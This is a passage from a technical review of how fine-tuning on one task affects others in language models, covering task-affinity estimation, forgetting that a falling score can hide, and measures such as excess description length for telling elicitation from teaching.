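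The main test used 100 tasks on part of YouTube's social network. Each task was to predict which users belonged to a particular community. Li, Sharma and Zhang computed the true affinities by full training and compared them with the estimates. They also tried averaging the estimates from five base models.

| | Error | Computation, as a share of full training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one base model | 7.0% | 0.8% |
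| Pairs, five base models | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Groups of ten, one base model | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Groups of ten, five base models | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The main result, an error of 2.7 percent for 3 percent of the computation, therefore applies to groups of ten. The estimates for pairs were about half as accurate. GPU time fell by less than computation did, by a factor of about 5 for groups and 11 for pairs. On a larger network with 500 tasks, Grad-TAG took 112 GPU hours, while Li, Sharma and Zhang estimate that full training on all the pairs would have taken more than 8,000. Its error was within 5 percent on a sample of 2,000 of those pairs.

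These errors look smaller than they are because the formula divides the sum of squared errors by the sum of squared true scores. Their square roots give a typical error of about 16 percent for groups and 24 percent for pairs.

A low error also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a model scores 80 percent on recipes after joint training with chess and 82 percent after joint training with gardening, an estimate of 81 percent for both is off by just over 1 percent but doesn't show which partner is better. The affinities are test results of this kind, so a method can estimate their general level accurately and still miss the differences between partners.

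There is evidence that this happens in language models. In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated the accuracy of models fine-tuned on random sets of three language datasets to within 5 percent of the true values, using about a hundredth of the computation. But the correlation between estimated and true performance was at most 0.6, so the estimates explained at most 36 percent of the variation between combinations.

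### When the linear approximation should hold

The approximation is good when fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Li, Sharma and Zhang checked this by fine-tuning their base models on random sets of tasks and comparing the real outputs with the linear estimates. When the weights had moved by 1 percent of their overall size, the squared error was under 0.05 percent in all three networks they tried. When the weights had moved by 10 percent, the error was 3.4 percent for the social-network model and about half a percent for two language models. On the two datasets they checked, 94 percent of the fine-tuned models stayed within 10 percent.

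The weights stay close to their starting values partly because the base model has already trained on every task in the set, and partly because the tasks are similar. In one of the language datasets, the 100 tasks were 100 different instructions for the same data. Fine-tuning the model again on ten of them changes the weights only slightly. Learning an ability the model lacks would probably take larger changes, and the gradients would shift during training. The approximation is therefore least reliable when a model has to learn something new.

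Training the base model on every task also rules out an obvious safety use, because a developer estimating transfer involving a dangerous capability would first have to train the model on it. Li, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by taking gradients from an ordinary pretrained model. They fine-tune with adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The adapters' weights moved by less than 0.2 percent of the size of the whole model, and the linear approximation had an error of under 1 percent for standard adapters, even in a model with 34 billion parameters. The method still requires labelled examples of every task and full access to the model's weights and gradients.

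Other researchers use the gradients more directly by checking whether two tasks push the shared weights in the same direction. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) derives affinity scores from the gradients and weight updates of a single joint training run, and reports that the scores correlate well with the true gains from joint training. These scores may depend on the data as well as the tasks. Zhang and Cheng (2026) studied small models of molecular properties in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, and found that gradient similarity reflected real relationships between the tasks only when they shared enough training inputs.

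### One adapter for each of 309 tasks

In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (November 2026), Chanda, Sureka and colleagues filled in the simple table from the start of this section for 309 tasks, using one training run per row. The tasks came from public collections used to teach language models to follow instructions, and included answering questions about a passage, solving arithmetic problems and writing subject lines for emails. Many tasks shared a dataset and differed only in how the prompt was worded.

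Chanda and colleagues trained one adapter for each task on Qwen2-7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters. They then tested each of the 309 resulting models on up to 2,048 held-out examples from every task and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct response. Testing all 95,481 combinations of model and task required no further training, and computing the affinities took about 16 hours on eight GPUs. Adding another task would take one more training run and about 600 more tests.

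To get the affinity between recipes and gardening, take the held-out gardening examples. For each one, divide the probability that the recipes model gives the correct response by the probability that the gardening model gives it, and take the logarithm. Average this over all the gardening examples. Then do the same for the recipe examples with the two models swapped, and average the two results. In symbols, for tasks i and j,

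affinity = ½ × [ average over j's examples of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) + average over i's examples of log(pⱼ / pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities from the models trained on i and j. In practice the logarithms are averages per token, so that long responses don't dominate.

Each model usually does best on its own task, so the affinity is usually negative. It was negative for 95 percent of the pairs, and the mean was −0.43. An affinity near zero means that each model predicts the other's data about as well as the model trained on that data.

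One limitation of the formula as a measure of distance is that it averages the two directions. Suppose the recipes model falls short of the gardening model by 0.5 on gardening, while the gardening model falls short of the recipes model by only 0.1 on recipes. The affinity is −0.3, the same as if both fell short by 0.3. To judge whether training on recipes brings a model closer to gardening, we need the 0.5, which can't be recovered from the average. This can matter a lot, given how much transfer between languages in *ATLAS* depended on the direction.

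The formula also leaves out how the model did before any fine-tuning, so the score doesn't measure transfer. Suppose the original model's average log-probability on gardening answers was −1.00, and gardening training raises it to −0.95 while recipe training lowers it to −1.05. The recipes model is then only 0.10 behind the gardening model, which looks like a close relationship even though recipe training made the model worse at gardening. Affinity can be high simply because neither kind of training changed the log-probability much.

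Both features are acceptable for Chanda and colleagues' purpose, which was to decide how much of each task to include in a training mixture. Knowing which tasks overlap helps with that, whatever the direction of transfer.

### Task vectors and their cosine similarity

Comparing only the models' weights would take less compute. A task vector is the weights of a model fine-tuned on a task minus its original weights. If two tasks changed the weights in the same direction, their task vectors have a cosine similarity of 1. Once the models are fine-tuned, this comparison needs no test data.

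Chanda and colleagues found that cosine similarity carried little information about task structure. Among tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, cosine similarities were low and nearly uniform, while a chart of similarities based on probabilities showed distinct blocks of related tasks.

This evidence is fairly weak because it rests on a visual comparison for one collection of tasks, and Chanda and colleagues didn't check either chart against measured transfer. They also say they computed the cosines from a single compressed layer of the model, so a comparison of all the weights might do better. Still, the finding fits with other results. Li, Sharma and Zhang describe the cosine similarity between models' weights as a noisy measure, and in the *RL's Razor* experiments the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. Many different changes to a network's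 weights can have almost the same effect on its answers, so the direction of a change may be a poor indicator of what the network has learned.

### Does an affinity measured on one model hold for another?

At first sight, the 309-task study suggests that affinities can be computed once and reused, which would save a lot of work. Chanda and colleagues used their affinities to build a single training mixture, with a formula that favours tasks with a high total affinity to all the others and penalises putting a lot of weight on tasks that are similar to each other. They used the mixture to fine-tune Qwen2-7B and two models that were not used to compute the affinities, Llama-2-7B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. For each model, they compared the mixture with five other ways of choosing the data, on six benchmarks and with 25,000 or 50,000 training examples.

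The mixture had the best score in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and the four exceptions were all on a test of following instructions. It led the next-best method by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 points on Qwen2-7B and Llama-2-7B. On Qwen3.5-9B, it led by 3.2 points with the smaller budget and 5.6 with the larger one. The mixture also beat a method that uses examples from each benchmark to select separate data for it. So a mixture derived from one model can work well on others, including one from a different developer.

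However, the mixture depends very little on the affinity between any particular pair of tasks. It gave weight to 206 of the 309 tasks, and among those the weights followed each task's total affinity almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.999). When Chanda and colleagues removed the penalty for similar pairs, only 3.5 percent of the weight moved. The 309 totals therefore nearly determine the mixture, even though there are 47,586 pairs. The mixture could work just as well on Llama-2-7B even if the affinity between recipes and gardening were quite different there, provided both tasks were still broadly useful.

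The good results on other models are therefore evidence that some tasks are widely useful for training, whichever of these models one starts from, but they do not show that the affinity between two particular tasks carries over from one model to another. Testing that would require computing the table on a second model and comparing the entries, and Chanda and colleagues computed it only on Qwen2-7B.

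## What does it show when training on one task harms another?

The size of negative transfer depends on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a gardening quiz and falls to 50 percent after training on chess. Compared with the original model, the chess training lowered its score by 10 points. Now suppose both versions train on the same 500 gardening examples, and the chess-trained model reaches 85 percent while the original reaches only 80. By this second comparison, the chess training helped. The first comparison measures what the model can do now, and the second measures how easily it learns.

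Vu and colleagues used the second kind of baseline when they fine-tuned BERT on one task and then another. Most of the experiments below use the first kind, which compares a model's performance before and after training on something else.

### Three causes of a lower score

One cause is a conflict between gradients. For a small training step on task A, the effect on task B is roughly

change in B's loss ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

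where η is the learning rate and g_A and g_B are the two tasks' gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (−1, 1). Both losses fall if the second weight decreases, but the tasks pull the first weight in opposite directions. The product g_A · g_B is −2 + 1 = −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a step that helps A raises B's loss by about 0.1. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, observed opposed gradients in a model that could answer questions about one set of invented people and was starting to learn about another.

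Forgetting is the loss of something the model had stored. Gradient conflict can cause it, but a conflict at one moment in training doesn't show that the model has permanently lost anything.

A score can also fall because the model now answers in the wrong form. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) gives an early demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on a true-or-false task and tested it on quiz questions, with one worked example in each prompt. At the very beginning of fine-tuning, as its accuracy on the training task rose, its quiz scores fell drastically and it began answering quiz questions with "True" or "False". But *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) reports this effect mainly for models that trained on classification and then had to generate text.

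### Thirteen visual tasks

The vision-language experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues found some of the largest losses. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL on each of 13 visual tasks, using four random seeds, and scored each result as the gain divided by the gap to the ceiling. The table shows some of the strongest effects and how they varied with model size.

| Trained on → tested on | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
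|---|---|---|---|
| Object localisation → visual similarity | −0.25 | −1.94 | +0.57 |
| Counting → visual similarity | +0.17 | −0.63 | +0.68 |
| Semantic correspondence → visual correspondence | +0.22 | +0.48 | +0.59 |
| Visual correspondence → semantic correspondence | +0.01 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Visual similarity → forensic detection | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.36 |

In the visual similarity task, the model picks which of two images looks more like a third. In localisation, it picks which of two boxes correctly marks an object. In visual correspondence, it finds the same point in two pictures, while in semantic correspondence it finds the point with the closest meaning, such as the ear of a different dog. In forensic detection, it spots a synthetic image.

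Transfer between the two correspondence tasks depended strongly on its direction. In the largest model, training on semantic correspondence helped visual correspondence about as much as training on visual correspondence itself. Training on visual correspondence had no effect on semantic correspondence in the largest model and harmed it in the middle-sized one.

The worst result, −1.94, is a fall in accuracy from about 85 percent to 56.5, on a task where guessing gives 50. The model may have lost the ability, but localisation is also a choice between two options, so it may instead have learned a habit of answering that suited one task but not the other. Sachdeva and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and note that this format can hide some failures and patterns of transfer.

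The gains show signs of a similar effect. Before any fine-tuning, the largest model scored only about 62 percent on visual similarity, well below the mid-sized one. Sachdeva and colleagues found that training on any of the other 12 tasks raised its score to between 83 and 88 percent, with counting raising it the most. Training on almost anything in the same question format probably brought out an ability the model already had, since it is hard to believe that all 12 tasks teach a model to judge similarity.

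The measure also exaggerates losses that start from a high score. A gain can score at most 1, but a loss on a 200-question test could in principle score −199. Training on counting lowered the middle model's visual similarity score from 85 to 76 percent, which the measure records as −0.63. Training on localisation lowered the smallest model's score from 59 to 48 percent. That drop is slightly larger in percentage points, but the measure records it as only −0.25.

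### Band gaps, dielectric constants and crystals

Training on one task rarely caused large losses on another in a study of scientific tasks. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, evaluated 25 language models on four tasks. The two numerical tasks were predicting a material's band gap (the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current) and its dielectric constant (how the material responds to an electric field). The two symbolic tasks were naming a compound's crystal system and completing facts about materials. The researchers fine-tuned models on each task and tested them on all four.

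Each numerical task helped the other. After training on band gaps alone, GPT-4.1's typical error on dielectric constants fell from 16 to 7.9, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 14 to 10. Training on dielectric constants reduced Mixtral-8x7B's error on band gaps from 1.7 to 1.3 electronvolts, but GPT-4o's only from 1.5 to 1.4. Venugopal and colleagues suggest that the two tasks share an internal representation of how composition relates to properties. Part of the gain could also come from models learning only to answer with small numbers. The band gaps in the data were all between 0 and 8, and most dielectric constants are also small, so this habit would have reduced large errors. Transfer achieved only part of the improvement from direct training, which brought the best model's error on dielectric constants down to 1.8.

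Training on numerical tasks did little to improve performance on symbolic tasks, and vice versa. Models trained on band gaps scored 13 to 35 percent on crystal systems, compared with 13 to 39 percent for untrained models.

Most of the remaining changes were within the noise, and Venugopal and colleagues report minimal evidence of serious forgetting. They counted a change as significant if it exceeded one standard deviation of the original model's results. Chance alone would often produce a larger change, so the test was more likely to exaggerate losses than to miss them. But the original models got only 2 to 6 percent of the fact-completion questions right, so those scores could hardly fall. The researchers also left out any question for which a model gave no readable answer in ten attempts, so a severe change of answer format could have gone unrecorded.

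### What predicts transfer besides similarity

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, found that the subject of the training data was an unreliable guide to transfer, as we would expect if answer format and habits matter this much. They trained nine adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each on a single dataset, and tested them on ten tasks covering mathematics, code, language inference, sentiment and toxicity.

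Training on code almost doubled the score on school mathematics problems, from 9.8 to 19.2 percent. Training on arithmetic with large numbers raised it only to 13.4 percent, although arithmetic is nominally part of the same subject. Training on mathematics barely changed the code score, which went from 21.6 to 20.5 percent. Krishna and colleagues point out that the answers in the code dataset were similar in length to worked solutions of school problems, while the arithmetic answers were very short. But code and arithmetic differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that length was the cause.

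Their evidence about the balance of labels is better, because they changed little else. They trained two adapters to classify sentiment in shop reviews, one on reviews in their natural proportions, which were mostly positive, and the other on a version in which half the reviews were negative. On film reviews, the adapter trained on the natural proportions scored 77 percent and the one trained on the balanced version scored 58 percent.

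The sharpest drop was also on shop reviews. The original model classified 63.6 percent of them correctly as positive, neutral or negative. After training on language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it got 5.9 percent. Random guessing among three labels would get a third right, so the model must have been giving wrong or unusable answers systematically. Neutral reviews made up 4.9 percent of the data and "neutral" is also a label in language inference, so it may have been calling nearly everything neutral. These reviews are easy to classify. A Llama model with a third as many parameters scored 91 percent when its prompt contained three worked examples.

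Overall similarity in style or meaning did not consistently predict which classification datasets would help with mathematics. The inference dataset closely resembled the mathematics training data but did not help. Training on shop reviews, which were very different in style from the mathematics data, raised the school mathematics score from 9.8 to 14.6 percent. These results come from one small model, and another language model marked its answers.

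### Does training on mathematics carry over to other abilities?

Many developers train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the side effects by training several versions of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions. They trained some versions to imitate a larger model's solutions, with or without its reasoning, and another with reinforcement learning. They then gave every version four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

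| Training | Average on the four tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.2% |
| Supervised, with the larger model's reasoning | 21.1% |
| Supervised, without it | 29.0% |

This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models, and the ones trained with reinforcement learning again transferred better.

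Two later papers attribute much of the difference to how researchers ran the supervised training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they saw the same pattern, with much higher mathematics scores, small gains on some other tests and losses on the rest. When they continued for eight passes, several scores dipped, recovered and then rose above the original model's. Accuracy rose from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 64.2 to 68.9 percent on following instructions. In the earlier experiment, the version trained on the larger model's reasoning had dropped from 69.2 to 42.3 percent on the same instruction-following test.

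So a test partway through training can show a gain or a loss depending on when someone runs it. The dip often coincided with answers becoming very long, and they shortened again as scores recovered. Scores did not always recover. Training on a dataset of poorer solutions cut the model's coding score from 37.5 to 20.4 percent, and weaker models gained little or got worse even with good data.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) that comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised training usually give the two methods different amounts of data. Reinforcement learning samples many solutions to each question (eight in their set-up), while supervised training typically uses one. With one correct solution per question, supervised training transferred worse than reinforcement learning to 12 tests of general reasoning. When they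 gave it the same total number of solutions, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it did about as well. It did better when they mixed solutions from two models.

Answer format may be distorting this comparison too. One of the 12 tests was MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The original model scored 9.2 percent on it, the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7 percent, and the one trained on a stronger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent, far below what guessing would score. Mathematics training is also unlikely to have multiplied the model's knowledge of many subjects by five, so much of the gain from reinforcement learning probably came from giving answers in a format that could be scored. This test accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

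The amount and source of the data, the length of training and the strength of the model can each change how training on mathematics affects other abilities. It therefore isn't safe to say that supervised training harms those abilities and reinforcement learning doesn't.

### A lower score and a nearer capability

Suppose a company trains its model on ordinary biology, and the model's score on a test of a dangerous capability goes down. The drop doesn't show that the training moved the model away from that capability, even if refusals played no part, because the score can fall while the ability remains recoverable with little further training.

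Zheng and colleagues trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, then fine-tuned it on facts about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of fine-tuning, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

To find out what the model still knew, they took copies of it at many points in this training, gave each copy one pass through half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The facts were arbitrary, so practising on one person's birthday couldn't reveal another's. Accuracy on the unpractised half was close to 100 percent for the copy taken after the first 150 steps and 96 percent for the copy taken at the end. The model had therefore kept nearly all the facts, even though the drop in accuracy made them look lost. The experiment doesn't show how little retraining would have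 been enough, because half of the original questions is a large set.

A model sometimes recovers forgotten facts without retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of facts, then only on new facts whose answers overlapped with those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

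They explained this with a small model of memory in which each fact has a key, the input used to look it up. Every key is a mixture of a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

key = √α × (shared part) + √(1 − α) × (own part)

Because of the shared part, a training step on any new fact also moves the internal representations of all the old ones. If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, the errors push every representation in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The model then favours answers from that half and can't retrieve facts whose answers lie in the other half. But the representations barely move relative to one another, so the information is still there. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift starts to interfere with recalling them, and further training reverses it. When Palit and colleagues removed the effect of the shift by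 hand, recall of the old facts returned almost completely.

### When the loss is real

Some interference does destroy knowledge, which is the best reason to take a falling score seriously. In the small memory model, each new fact also moves the old representations in ways that differ from fact to fact. These changes build up, and undoing the common shift restores less and less as training continues. When the answers to the new facts were spread over the whole vocabulary, forgetting was slow and lasting, with no sudden collapse. The missing 4 percent in the earlier experiment may be a loss of this kind. A model that has lost a fact has to learn it again, so it now needs more training to get back to a set level.

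The size of the drop in score doesn't show whether the loss is permanent. In these experiments, the sudden fall to around 10 percent was mostly reversible. The gradual decline was permanent, but a company that judged by the score alone would find it less worrying.

To decide between them, a researcher has to compare how much training the model needs to reach the target score before and after the benign training, as in the Portuguese example. Both versions of the model must train on the same examples with the same method, and the scores must come from unseen questions. The table gives invented results for a model that trained on chess, with a target of 80 percent on a gardening quiz.

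| | Gardening score | Gardening examples needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before chess training | 60% | 400 |
| After, if the knowledge is only hidden | 35% | 420 |
| After, if much of it is gone | 35% | 1,500 |
| After, if chess also made gardening easier to learn | 35% | 250 |

The score after training is the same in all three cases, but gardening is about as far away as before in one, much further in another and closer in the third. A control model given the same amount of training on something else, such as music, would show whether the effect came from chess in particular or from extra training of any kind. The researcher should also repeat the runs with different random seeds, since the difference between 400 and 420 examples could easily be due to chance.

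## How can fine-tuning that reveals an ability be told from fine-tuning that teaches one?

Elicitation uses prompting or light fine-tuning to bring out an ability that a model already has. Teaching is fine-tuning that gives a model an ability it lacked. In the Portuguese example, model B mostly needed elicitation and model A needed teaching, although both started with the same score.

The two models differ in how they respond to training. Research on elicitation and teaching comes closest, in the published literature, to measuring the distance between capabilities, because it examines how much more training a given model needs to reach a given level.

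Counting training examples is a rough way to measure how much fine-tuning teaches a model, because the model may learn nothing from an example it could already predict, while another example may change its answers to thousands of questions. In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL), which measures in bits how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data.

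### Adding up the losses

To compute EDL, a researcher records the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it. The researcher adds up these losses and subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example in bits, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on held-out examples of the same task. EDL per example is therefore the average loss during the first pass through the data, minus L.

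Suppose two models, C and D, each train on four questions about gardening.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each example, in order | 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 |
| Sum of the losses | 4.5 | 9 |
| Final loss on new questions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four times the final loss | 2 | 4 |
| EDL | 2.5 bits | 5 bits |

Both models did equally badly on the first question. C reached its best performance after one example, as we'd expect of a model that already had the gardening knowledge and only needed an example of the kind of answer the questions called for. D improved a little with each example. Training put twice as much information into D as into C, but D still ended up the worse model.

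So a larger EDL doesn't mean a better result, and two EDL values are hard to compare unless the models finish at the same level. Suppose D trains on a fifth example, with a loss of 1, and its final loss falls to 0.5. Its losses over the five examples total 10 bits, so its EDL is 10 − 5 × 0.5 = 7.5 bits. C reached the same final loss after one example, with an EDL of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 bits. By this measure, D started three times as far from that level as C did.

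### Why the difference counts as information

The loss on an answer is also the number of bits needed to encode it with an efficient code built from the model's predictions. The less probability the model assigns to an answer, the longer its code.

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with a story about two people. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have the same one. Bob has the original model, the same training program with all its settings, and the training questions without their answers. Alice could send him the new weights, but that might take billions of bits. She sends the answers instead:

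1. Alice encodes the first answer using the original model's predictions, and Bob decodes it with his own copy.
2. They both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
3. Alice encodes the next answer using the updated model, and they carry on until Bob has every answer.

The message is ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ bits long. Bob can then make further passes through the same data, just as Alice did, without receiving any more bits. If these passes lower the final loss, they raise EDL.

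At the end Bob has Alice's model. If she now sends him the answers to n new questions, they will take about n × L bits. The original message was longer, and the extra bits went into improving the model. The rest was detail that even the finished model can't predict.

An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of that kind could reach, which in practice nobody knows. EDL instead subtracts the loss the finished model achieved, so a researcher can compute it from an ordinary training log and one test.

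### When EDL is zero or negative

EDL can't be negative on average if no training step tends to make the model worse at examples it hasn't seen. Each example is new to the model when its loss is added to the sum, so its expected loss is the model's average loss on unseen examples at that point in training. If training never tends to raise that average, each loss in the sum is on average at least as high as the final loss.

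The condition fails if the learning rate is too high, or if training continues until the model memorises its examples and gets worse on new ones. A model with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 1 that ends with a final loss of 1.5 has unlearned something, and its EDL is 4 − 6 = −2 bits. A small negative value can also arise by chance from a single dataset.

Random labels should give an EDL of about zero. Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs of birds by picking one of four names at random for each. The best a model can do is give each name a probability of one quarter, which gives a loss of 2 bits per photograph before, during and after training. EDL is then 2,000 − 2,000 = 0, however long the training lasts. A model might memorise all 1,000 labels, but that wouldn't help it predict the label of a new photograph.

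This assumes that the model starts out suitably unsure. A model that began by calling every bird a robin would learn to be less certain, and its EDL would be positive even though the labels are meaningless. Any real measurement therefore needs a control run with shuffled labels. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels. Shuffling preserves the labels' format, so this result also suggests that learning the format contributed little to the values they measured.

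A low EDL is ambiguous without the scores. It can mean that the model needed very little information to do well, that it already did well before fine-tuning, or that it learned nothing.

### How much can one example do?

A handful of yes-or-no labels can change a model a lot, even though each carries at most one bit, because the benefit of an example can recur on every later question. Suppose a model can convert recipe quantities into any of eight units, but has no information about which unit is wanted, so it gives each a probability of one eighth. The first answer takes 3 bits to encode and establishes that the unit is grams, so later answers take none. EDL is 3 bits whether the training set has one example or a thousand, and every later answer takes 3 fewer bits to encode than it would have without training. Donoway and colleagues think elicitation works this way, with an example selecting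 one of several things the model can already do.

A broad test can hide a large improvement on a rare kind of question. If one gardening question in a hundred is about bonsai, and the model learns a rule that saves 4 bits on each of those, its average loss falls by only 0.04 bits. In general, a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions lowers the average loss by π × Δ. A company that measured EDL on general biology questions could therefore overlook a big improvement in one small and dangerous part of the subject.

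### How EDL changes with the size of the dataset

Donoway and colleagues repeat the fine-tuning with datasets of different sizes and look at how EDL per example changes, because a single EDL value doesn't show whether the model learned something new. They expect EDL per example to fall steadily when fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, since each additional example adds less, and to rise at first when fine-tuning teaches a new one.

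Their explanation for the rise is a model of a task made up of many separate pieces. Suppose the task is to name 100 species of bird, and the model has to see each species once to learn it. An unknown species costs 3 bits more than a known one. After one example, the model has learned a single species, so its average loss on new photographs falls by only 0.03 bits, and EDL is 0.03 bits. With more examples the model covers more species, and its earlier lessons become useful on more of the test. Once it knows nearly all the species, further examples are redundant. For K pieces that save Δ bits each,

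EDL / n ≈ (K × Δ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

This peaks at about 1.79 × K examples. The table compares it with the recipe model, whose total EDL is always 3 bits.

| Training examples | EDL per example, 100 bird species | EDL per example, choosing a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 179 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

The totals after 1,000 examples are about 300 bits for the birds and 3 bits for the unit.

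The contrast is less clear when elicitation takes more than an example or two. If a model needed 20 examples to settle on the right kind of answer, and its loss fell evenly over those 20, EDL per example would rise until about the twentieth and fall afterwards. A researcher who tried only datasets of 5, 10 and 15 examples would see the pattern expected of teaching. The shape of the curve is therefore informative only over a wide range of dataset sizes.

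Learning a format causes a similar problem. A model may have to learn to write "The answer is 12" before it gets any better at arithmetic. In Donoway and colleagues' main discussion, the model absorbs a burst of information early on as it learns the format, so EDL per example starts high, drops, and rises again as the real ability develops. In their more detailed calculation, where both losses fall at a constant rate, EDL per example rises from the beginning. The early part of the curve is therefore hard to interpret on any task with an unfamiliar format. They recommend counting the loss only on the words that give the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

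### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the main experiments with EDL. Across several families and sizes of language model, eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example elicited a large share of the performance the model could reach. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

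If a researcher calls fine-tuning elicitation because it took few bits, it is circular to then conclude that elicitation takes few bits. Researchers can avoid this by controlling what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment in which they first taught models a skill such as multiplication in operator notation. Fine-tuning on a task that had previously required teaching then behaved like elicitation, and it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* also reports controlled experiments in which prior knowledge caused the difference.

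Of the results so far, this one comes closest to what the company with the biology model wants to know. The experiment measured how much less a model needed in order to learn a task after it had been trained on another skill. However, that skill was chosen because the task depended on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether EDL would detect a smaller effect between two loosely related subjects.

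Donoway and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with adapters. An adapter did worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL per trained parameter passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. An adapter with 10,000 parameters would therefore start to fall behind somewhere between 100 and 1,000 bits of EDL in elicitation, but only beyond 10,000 bits in teaching. They have no theory that predicts these thresholds. The elicitation threshold can't be a limit on storage, since parameters of the same kind held far more in teaching.

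### How few parameters are enough?

Another way to limit the information that fine-tuning adds is to let it change only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures what share of the score gain from full fine-tuning a model still achieves when fine-tuning can adjust only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters.

If a model's score rises from 40 to 80 percent with full fine-tuning, and to 60 percent when only 50 parameters can change, those 50 parameters recover half of the gap. In the experiments, 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 percent of the gap, and a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. An S-shaped logistic curve described the relationship between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families.

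A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 200 bytes. The rules of algebra could not fit into 200 bytes, so nearly everything the model needed must already have been in its other weights. This is strong evidence for elicitation, at least for the part of the gap that so few parameters recover. The figures are upper bounds, because fewer parameters, chosen more carefully, might do as well.

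Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used a special kind of adapter to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

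Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution contains a lot of information about wording as well as mathematics, and nothing marks which parts matter to the model. A reward provides at most one bit of information, which is whether an attempt was right. If this explanation is correct, the number of parameters a task needs depends partly on how much irrelevant detail the training method makes the model learn.

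A tiny update doesn't imply a small amount of training, either. The 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes, but to find their values the training program went through 7,500 problems three times and generated four solutions to each problem on every pass, about 90,000 solutions in total. The model was extremely close to 91 percent if we measure distance by the number of parameters, but a good deal further away if we measure it by the amount of computation.

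Some of the gain may also come from the format of the test. In a second set of results, the same model scored 88 percent on GSM8K before training, instead of 76. Morris and colleagues took the 88 percent figure from another group's measurements. Training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the score to 92 percent, a gain of 4 points compared with 15 in the first experiment. The gains were larger on harder tests. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40 percent to 50 with 13 parameters and to 55 with full fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

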